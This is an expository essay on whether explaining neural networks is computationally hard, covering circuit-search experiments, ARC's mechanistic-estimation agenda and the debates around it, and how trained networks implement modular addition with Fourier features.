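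Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but good solvers exist. The bigger obstacle is listing the blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets among single components, then pairs, then triples, and compute a minimum hitting set for those found so far. Its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because adding the remaining blocking sets can't make the minimum smaller. If the hitting set is itself a faithful circuit, then no faithful circuit is smaller.

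A network with 34 components has 6,579 groups of one, two or three components. A network with a million components has about 10¹⁷ triples. The method is practical for large networks only if short blocking sets are enough and can be found without brute force.

### Searches on four image networks

The experiments ran on four small networks that researchers often use to test verifiers. One recognises handwritten digits, one recognises traffic signs, one sorts small photographs into ten classes, and TaxiNet uses runway images to estimate values for steering a taxiing aircraft. Each component was a single unit in the digit network and a filter in the others. A filter applies the same small pattern detector all over the image. Using filters as components makes the search much smaller, because each filter produces many values. In the photograph network, the eight filters in the first layer produce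 2,048 values.

In the main comparison, each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images. Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm in two ways. The first checked only those three images. The second used a verifier to prove that the circuit's output would stay close to the network's for every small change to the pixels.

| Network | Components | Circuit size, three images only | Share that survived small changes | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
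|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The unverified searches took less than a third of a second on average, but most of their circuits failed under small changes to the images. With verification, the same greedy search found robust circuits that were only slightly larger, so the failures came mostly from weak testing. This supports the suspicion that some unfaithful circuits in the literature result from crude methods rather than hard problems.

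The size of a circuit also depends on how strict the conditions on it are. When the allowed change to each pixel in the digit images rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 of 34 units to 28.8. Another experiment let the removed components take a range of values and set a much tighter tolerance. Its circuits in the photograph network kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and it isn't obvious that circuits this large explain anything.

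Hadad and colleagues tried exact minimisation only on the digit network, explaining 50 images one at a time. They listed blocking sets of up to three units and gave the verifier at most 30 seconds per query. Each image took thousands of queries, split across 14 parallel workers. No greedy circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the blocking sets, as expected if the test was monotonic. In some runs the greedy circuit matched the bound, and some of the hitting sets were faithful circuits.

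If the test was monotonic, those circuits are the smallest possible. This is evidence of easy instances, because the search found short circuits and gave a reason to think there were no shorter ones. By comparison, checking all of the digit network's roughly 17 billion possible circuits at one per second would take more than 500 years. But the bound didn't always match the size of the greedy circuit. When they differ, either the greedy algorithm missed a smaller circuit or the search needed larger blocking sets, and the sizes alone aren't enough to tell which.

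### Many valid circuits

The smallest circuit in a network may not be the only faithful one. The six-node XOR network from the same paper has 64 possible circuits, and 16 of them are faithful on every input. Five of these are irreducible, and a search could return any of them: node 1 alone, or one of the four pairs that combine node 2 or 3 with node 4 or 5.

Trained networks can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, enumerated their circuits, and found many different ones that reproduced the same behaviour. A researcher who finds a faithful circuit therefore can't assume that it is the only account of how the network works.

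However, having many faithful circuits in a network doesn't make the search harder. If anything, a search is more likely to find one.

For larger models, researchers have mostly tested circuits that had already been proposed. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The hand-built circuits fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Passing this kind of minimality test is much weaker than being the smallest circuit. It requires only local minimality, meaning that each component matters when removed alone, so the 2,001-unit circuit above would pass.

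Greedy searches have nonetheless produced many circuits that researchers found useful, which Adolfi and colleagues attribute to quasi-minimal circuits being easy to find. Hadad and colleagues make this more precise by proving that a greedy pass must go through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point if the empty circuit isn't faithful. This is true of any network, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that training has left structure a search can exploit.

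How much the greedy search improves on the binary search does depend on the network. On the digit network, the greedy search took longer than the binary search but returned smaller circuits, closer to the lower bound. Repeating the comparison on trained and untrained networks of the same size would show whether training narrows the gap between the two searches.

### Running times and growth

The running times don't show how the problem scales, because the four networks have different architectures, tasks and tolerances, and the TaxiNet searches ran without a graphics processor. The verifier also stopped after 45 seconds on any one query. The photograph network averaged about 41 seconds per component, so its total time partly reflects that limit, and some queries might have taken far longer without it.

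It is also hard to tell from small networks whether an algorithm's running time grows polynomially or exponentially. On a network with n components, an algorithm that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is faster than one that takes n² steps when n is 8, 34, 48 or 72. When n is 1,000, the exponential algorithm takes more than 10⁴¹ steps, while the polynomial one takes a million.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* shows how suddenly exact search can fail as the number of features grows. In its tests, a brute-force search for smallest sufficient reasons solved every case on two datasets with eight features. Within the time limit, it solved 14 of 61 cases with 13 features and none of 200 with 20. Brute force tries every subset, so this drop is expected. It shows how brute force scales, not how hard the problem is, and a better algorithm might have solved every case.

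A fair test of how search time grows with the size of trained networks would keep the task and the required accuracy of the circuits fixed, and run several search algorithms on each network. Repeated success would be good evidence that those algorithms can exploit some property of that family of networks. If every algorithm tested slowed down exponentially, that would be weaker evidence of hardness, because someone could still find a better one.

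## Finding the explanation while the network is trained

The searches described so far all start with a finished network. Training is itself a search, which adjusts the network's weights step by step. It might be easier to build up an explanation during training than to recover one afterwards.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued for finding explanations during training in the center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). He assumed that researchers would first find a formal definition of an explanation and a program that could check whether an explanation was good. Finding explanations would then be a search with a computable score, as training is.

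### Searching in step with training

Suppose an explanation never needs more parameters than the network it explains. Christiano's example is the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in the output of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Nobody could read an explanation that large, but a computer might find it with about as much computation as training the network takes.

The argument is simplest if training is an exhaustive search. If it takes n bits to describe a network, there are 2ⁿ networks to try, and at most about 2ⁿ⁺¹ explanations of n bits or fewer. For n = 20, that is about one million networks and at most about two million explanations. Both searches take a lot of compute when n is large, but the argument only compares them with each other. People want to explain networks that someone has managed to train, so finding an explanation is feasible if it takes about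 as much compute as training.

Christiano says the same holds for random search, but this also requires the explanation to be short compared with how hard the network was to find. Being short compared with the network itself is not enough, because a large network can be easy to find. If one network in a thousand is good enough, a random search finds one after about a thousand tries, while finding a single correct 20-bit explanation could still take a million.

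In a local search, each step tries random changes to the network and keeps one that lowers the loss. Suppose specifying a useful change takes ten bits, so each step needs about 1,000 tries. Training for 1,000 steps then takes about a million tries, whereas guessing all 10,000 bits at once could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A similar search could keep an explanation up to date if, at every step, changing at most ten bits turned a good explanation of the old network into a good explanation of the new one.

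Smallest explanations don't always change this smoothly. In the vertex-cover network for a cycle of 100 vertices, numbered in order, one smallest sufficient reason for the all-ones input consists of the 50 odd-numbered features. If training adds an edge between vertices 2 and 4, the odd-numbered features no longer touch every edge, and the only smallest reason is now the 50 even-numbered features, none of which were in the old one. But someone who didn't insist on the smallest reason could add feature 2 to the old one and have a sufficient reason with 51 features.

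Gradient descent is harder to analyse because it moves all the weights at once. Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument covering local search would extend to gradient descent, but he didn't give one.

### Explanations larger than the model

Christiano also raised a counterexample to his own starting assumption. It comes from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one square right and one square down.

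The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes two hypothetical sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. A fires and B follows exactly 100 steps later on 0.01% of steps, compared with 0.0001% if the sensors were independent. A model reproduces this pattern by randomly filling a large grid, with 10% of the cells alive, and then running the game's rules.

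An estimate that treats every cell as independent can't account for this. A better estimate uses the probability that the five cells of a glider appear by chance, about 0.004% per cell, and the fact that a glider passing A will reach B 100 steps later if nothing blocks it. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is less than half the true rate but 40 times the rate we get by assuming independence.

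The rules of the game take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some other correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, and then its explanation would be larger than the model. It could be larger by any amount, so searching only explanations the size of the model isn't enough.

Christiano answers that gliders cause a large correlation only because the grid is big enough for them to appear often. At 0.004% per cell, a grid of 160 by 160 cells contains about one glider on average. A search through random cells that uses as much computation as the model uses to simulate them should therefore find gliders too. A specific pattern of 250 cells would almost never appear by chance on a grid that size, so it wouldn't create a correlation that needed explaining.

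He therefore replaced the claim about size with the conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He called it plausible, though he had not proved it or found a clear counterexample.

### What the training history adds

The hardness theorems assume that the person looking for an explanation has only the final weights. Watching the training run can help if it exposes information that is hard to recover from those weights. For example, a training procedure might pick two huge primes and store only their product in the weights. Recovering the primes from the product could be infeasible, but anyone who watched the run would know them.

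Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a more general version of this point in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except its output on each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless. ARC instead plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

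However, finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard even with a full record of training. Anyone with a graph can train the vertex-cover network and keep that record, so a fast algorithm that used it to find smallest sufficient reasons would also find smallest vertex covers. But this result is about smallest explanations, and ARC's explanations don't have to be small.

### Whether every surprise has an explanation

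ARC thinks there is an explanation to find because of the no-coincidence principle, which comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why. A trained network is similarly surprising because its loss is far lower than a random network's.

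The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never send two different inputs to the same output. Suppose a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits never sends an input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n zeros. If n = 10 and the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of the roughly one million inputs ending in ten zeros has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

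The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program can check explanations of this coincidence. The program receives the circuit and an advice string, which points out the circuit's structure. It must accept every circuit with the property when given some advice string of polynomial length, and it must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Allowing exceptions among the remaining 1% matters because the existence of a program that never accepted a circuit without the property would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

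Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that short advice exists, and we might not be able to find it. The evidence for the principle behind the conjecture may also be biased. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) raises the possibility that the principle works well as a rule of thumb but is false in general. Mathematicians who rely on it will tend to avoid areas where it fails, so they won't come across many exceptions. I think this is a serious worry for mathematics as a whole, but somewhat less serious for trained networks, because we know that training produced their surprising behaviour.

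### Matching random sampling

By 2025 ARC had a more measurable goal, which was to make mechanistic estimates of a network's average output at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC deduces mechanistic estimates from the network's structure. Sampling, the ordinary method, means running the network on random inputs and taking the mean output. With 10,000 inputs, its typical error is about 1% of the output's standard deviation.

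For example, the network for the five-vertex cycle outputs 1 on 11 of the 32 possible inputs, or 34%. Each edge is covered (has at least one end at 1) with probability 3/4, so treating the five edges as independent gives an estimate of (3/4)⁵, or 24%. But neighbouring edges share a vertex, so if one edge is covered, the next is covered with probability 5/6. Correcting for this around the cycle gives 3/4 × (5/6)⁴, or 36%, which is much closer but still ignores the link between the last edge and the first.

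ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs behave like those 100.

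If the network really does always output 1, the estimator needs advice that explains why. ARC's matching sampling principle states that enough advice always exists. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an advice string π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that G:

- runs for at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs
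- has an average squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output
- is mechanistic.

ARC splits the network's input into two parts, c and x, so that the advice can't simply state the answer. The estimator has to give the average output over x for a random c, and there are far too many values of c for the advice to list all the answers.

The advice describes structure and leaves out accidents. ARC's example is a logic circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 about 49% of the time, when a simple estimate gives 50%. Perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. That is an ordinary fluctuation with no deeper reason. The advice would specify which ten bits matter, and the estimator would use its running time to check the combinations.

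Knowing a network's structure can also make it possible to estimate the probability of events that are too rare to sample. If a network fails only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions hold at once, the chance of failure is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes a few million samples, while waiting for a failure would take about 10¹⁸. ARC cares about such estimates mainly because it hopes to train AI systems to avoid catastrophic behaviour that no test would catch.

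The principle has different versions for different networks:

| Network | Where the advice comes from | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none needed | proofs for wide networks of fixed depth |
| Any weights at all | it only has to exist | unproved |
| Trained weights | an algorithm builds it during training | partial results for one very wide hidden layer |

The version for arbitrary weights is about description length, because nobody has to find the advice. The version for trained weights continues Christiano's argument. In it, the explaining algorithm gets the same random seed as the training algorithm, so it can follow the whole training run, and it must finish within a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles.

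The seed alone would not be enough advice, because the estimator doesn't have time to repeat the training. Winer discusses a similar case, AlphaZero, a system that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed would reproduce the whole network, but only by repeating the training. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

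The principle also allows a different explaining algorithm for every training algorithm, so even after proving it, researchers might still have to invent an explaining algorithm for the networks people actually train.

None of the hardness theorems directly rules out this principle. Counting exactly how many inputs make a network output 1 is #P-complete, but the estimator only needs to be as accurate as sampling, which is fast.

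### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with n units in every layer. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also normally distributed. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output without running it.

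Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum inside is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so we can calculate without sampling that the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If the layer is wide, a unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights, and the total is nearly normal even though the individual outputs aren't.

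To correct for the remaining difference, the method tracks cumulants, statistics that include means, variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. The method computes each layer's cumulants, up to some order K, from those of the layer before, and its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm matches sampling, up to constant factors, for a fixed number of layers. For a network of width n, a faster version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes n times as long, of order n²/ε². This holds when ε² is at most of order 1/n² and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. At a width of 256, sampling would need roughly 65,000 samples or more to be that accurate. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions, but the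 experiments used ReLU networks.

In those experiments, at a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

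The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events.

These results are for random networks, which haven't learned anything, so there is little in them to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares ARC's goal to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of gradient descent. ARC doesn't have this step yet. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order ones would miss them.

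One experiment may already show the problem. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the loss to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that this may be because their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stopped being random as it learned.

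ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the output weights. In 2025 ARC believed it could learn suitable advice alongside training, but it hadn't finished the algorithm that turns the advice into an estimate. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem involving this kind of structure, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

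### Brute facts and limited effort

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and then wrote a series of posts explaining why he doubted its plans. ARC recommends them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Christiano almost certainly wrote the long reply that appeared in 2026 under Matolcsi's post on explanations. Its author mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano announced his return as executive director that year in *Returning to ARC*. That announcement draws the same distinction as the reply, between learning about the environment and "testing computational machinery".

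Matolcsi's biggest worry was that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The full explanation involves American history, which isn't in the weights, so an explanation of the model has to take the pairing as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, it is unclear what stops someone from treating "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as another one, which would defeat the purpose of explaining the model.

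Christiano replied that ARC had changed its position. It used to expect that some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, would count as brute facts. It now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system. In chess, for example, it should be possible to deduce how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC needs brute facts only for data from an unknown source, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the network's performance. This favors a fact like "Obama follows Barack" over "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

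This is a sensible way to separate the two examples, but it is still only a plan. Christiano says ARC could test it once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't do yet.

Matolcsi also asked how to direct a search for explanations when its budget is limited. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it reached anything relevant to deception. He thought that solving this problem was crucial for explaining anything interesting, and that ARC didn't know how to solve it.

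According to Christiano's reply, ARC no longer needs to divide the effort this way. It now hopes to build a single explanation of everything the network has learned during training, with about as many parameters as the network. There will always be endless unstructured details, but ARC leaves those to the estimator, which can work out more of them with more time. A very specific question might need its own extra advice. Christiano concedes that a choice remains about which facts to learn about the data, and he proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss.

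I think this answers the objection as Matolcsi put it, because someone who can explain everything doesn't need to choose what to explain. But the 2022 conjecture left open whether explaining everything is feasible. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%, and Christiano gives only about a 10% chance that ARC will meet its most ambitious goals in time to matter. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He also says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the very small trained networks in its AlgZoo collection to that standard would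 be a huge milestone.

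## Modular arithmetic

Researchers have already explained some trained networks well, though by a looser standard than ARC's. The best-known examples do modular addition, written a + b mod p, which gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, 10 + 5 is 3. These networks are the strongest evidence that gradient descent can produce structure that a search for explanations could exploit.

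### Adding with waves

Suppose p is 7 and a network has to add 3 and 5. The answer is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. One way to get there is to space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that the number n sits at the angle 2πn/7 and has the coordinates cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which takes only multiplication and subtraction of coordinates:

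cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 3 and 5, this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine for the number 1. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer c and outputs the candidate with the highest logit. It can use the same identities to combine the coordinates of a + b with those of c to give cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

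With one circle, the runners-up are uncomfortably close. The candidates 0 and 2 both score 0.62. The remedy is to use several circles, on which consecutive numbers are one, two or three places apart. This spacing, k, is the frequency, because the cosine goes through k full waves as n goes once around the dial. The logit for c is the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over all the frequencies in use.

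| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The waves all peak together at the right answer and cancel out everywhere else.

### Reading the algorithm out of a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this algorithm in a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers (its embedding), moves information between symbols with components called attention heads, and passes the result through a multilayer perceptron. This one had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units in the perceptron, and p was 113.

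The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of the training sums right but failed on the others until roughly the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Although the training data contains no reference to waves, the embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency wouldn't reliably separate the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

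Nanda and colleagues tested this reading in several ways:

- The sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Using that formula in place of the network's own logits lowered the loss on unseen sums from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
- For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.
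- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut it by 70%.
- The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the hidden layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, when guessing at random would give 4.73.

The improvements are the most persuasive evidence because substituting the formula should have hurt performance if it had missed something important. Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results, though they used different combinations of three or four frequencies each.

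Knowing the algorithm also let researchers trace how it formed. In saved copies of the network, the waves grew steadily between the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, before accuracy jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that measurements of this kind have worked most completely for grokking, but that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism. The training history therefore confirmed an explanation researchers had already found, whereas ARC hopes to use the history to find the explanation.

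### What the search cost

Once someone suspects that a network uses waves, finding their frequencies takes very little computation. A discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the 113-by-512 table of weights that connects the hidden units to the logits, and kept the frequencies with large entries. Even a slow version of the transform needs only about 6.5 million multiplications for a table this size, and the standard fast version needs far fewer. By comparison, trying every subset of the hidden units would mean testing about 10¹⁵⁴ circuits.

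Thinking of waves was the hard part. The idea came from people who knew that the task was modular addition and knew some mathematics that suits it. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort.

To see how much the idea contributes, suppose someone replaced the 113 numbers with meaningless symbols in a random order. Training would go just as well, because each number has its own separate input to the network. But the weights, listed in the order of the symbols, would look like noise. Someone who guessed that the symbols formed a dial could recover the waves by picking one symbol, using the network to add it to itself repeatedly until every symbol had appeared, and listing the weights in that order. This would take little more than a hundred runs of the network, but someone without that guess would have no reason to try it.

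Still, people only had to think of using the transform once, because it also works on networks with other starting weights, other primes and more layers. *Assign and Add* (2026) identified the same circuit in a network trained on a harder task that includes modular addition. One hidden unit's activity in that network matched the known formula for frequency 11 almost perfectly.

This evidence directly supports the two premises most important to the case for setting the hardness theorems aside, that networks trained on this task share a structure and that a fast algorithm uses it to explain them. For this family, the evidence passes the three-part test if the question is how the network adds. It doesn't answer every question in the theorems. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is trivial here, because changing either number changes the answer, so both are always needed. But the transform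 doesn't identify the smallest circuit. In the first network, for example, it doesn't show how few of the 44 hidden units that shared frequency 14 would be enough.

The evidence also applies only to this family of networks. It isn't obvious how a Fourier transform would help explain, for example, networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the algorithm above the name "clock" and described networks that seemed to use a different one. These networks average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

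A network can add two numbers on a twelve-hour clock face by finding which line through the centre their midpoint is on, or which pizza slice of the face it is in. For example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, and their midpoints are all on the line through 2 and 8. The first two midpoints lie towards 2, with the second closer to the centre, and the third lies towards 8. Each possible answer has its own line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the exact centre. The pairs 11 and 5 and 12 and 6 therefore have the same midpoint, although the first adds up to 4 and the second to 6.

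The pizza's logit at frequency k is therefore the clock's logit multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues studied a network with p = 59 whose attention heads always gave both numbers equal weight. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, and the clock formula for about 75%. When they gradually turned normal attention back on, networks switched from pizzas to clocks at a fairly sharp threshold.

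*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) points out that if small networks trained on a single task can learn unrelated circuits, finding the circuits in a large model could be combinatorially difficult.

They argue that the difference was mostly an illusion. They took Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks and, for each frequency, analyzed all the hidden units together instead of one by one. In both networks, the units' inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding positions, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They also proved that a clock can't arise at this point in the network under conditions that trained networks almost always met in their tests. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

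This fits an earlier finding in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits of a supposed pizza network, while the pizza formula explained 86%. Most hidden units also carried a weak wave at double their main frequency, which corrected the pizza algorithm's mistakes on nearly opposite numbers. So a network can use the pizza algorithm internally and still produce logits close to the clock's.

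Fourier analysis identified the right frequencies from the start. Working out how the network combined them took more than two years, even though this is perhaps the most closely studied family of trained networks.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. With two, three and four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in tangled three-dimensional curves, and the paper left most of these unexplained. However, the test for circularity was strict, requiring each of the embedding's four main directions of variation to be almost a pure wave. If two frequencies are about equally strong, the standard method for finding those directions can blend them, so some networks that failed the test may still have used ordinary waves.

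### One template for many networks

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14.

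A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a wave can still narrow down the answer. Each hidden unit responds to candidates that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so with a few frequencies, only the right answer has support from all of them.

How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, when the number of frequencies is greater than

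(2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a 10% lead when p is 113, and twelve are enough when p is about a million. The first figure is close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. In experiments with very different values of p, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

Hardness results describe how the difficulty of explaining a network grows with its size. Networks trained on modular arithmetic can be made arbitrarily large, yet their explanations stay short and their frequencies remain quick to find. The account held for perceptrons and transformers with up to four layers. Over much of the range of training settings, replacing hidden units with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy.

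The one exception to the logarithmic rule is networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces this number, but they don't know why.

### Why training finds waves

In 2023 Depen Morwani and colleagues gave a partial answer based on the margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by making its weights larger, which widens the gaps. But training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The combination favours networks that get a large margin from small weights.

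The dial of seven shows why this favours a mixture of waves. With frequency 1 alone, the margin is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. With all three frequencies it is 3.5, or about 1.17 per frequency, so the same effort produces about three times the margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs reaches the largest possible margin only if it uses every frequency and each unit uses just one. Researchers had already found these features in trained networks of this kind.

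However, a theorem about the best solution doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the theorem relies on a non-standard way of penalising large weights. The paper analyses the training process itself. A hidden unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, one frequency grows exponentially faster than the rest, until the unit contains almost nothing else. It is the frequency that starts out strongest and whose waves in the unit's input and output weights are best aligned.

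The main proofs cover idealised training from small starting weights, in networks whose units square their inputs. But in experiments with 512 ordinary ReLU units and p = 23, every unit also converged to a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies.

For this task, there is a theoretical reason why training should produce the structure, as well as many observations that it does. Researchers had less than this for industrial SAT formulas during the decades when solvers were already handling them. It is less clear how far the theoretical reason extends, because ordinary text and photographs have no symmetry as exact as that of modular addition. Moving one input a step around the dial always moves the answer by one step, and waves are the natural way to describe that symmetry mathematically.

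### Shuffling instead of adding

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two is itself one of the 120 rearrangements. Unlike in addition, the order of the rearrangements can change the result.

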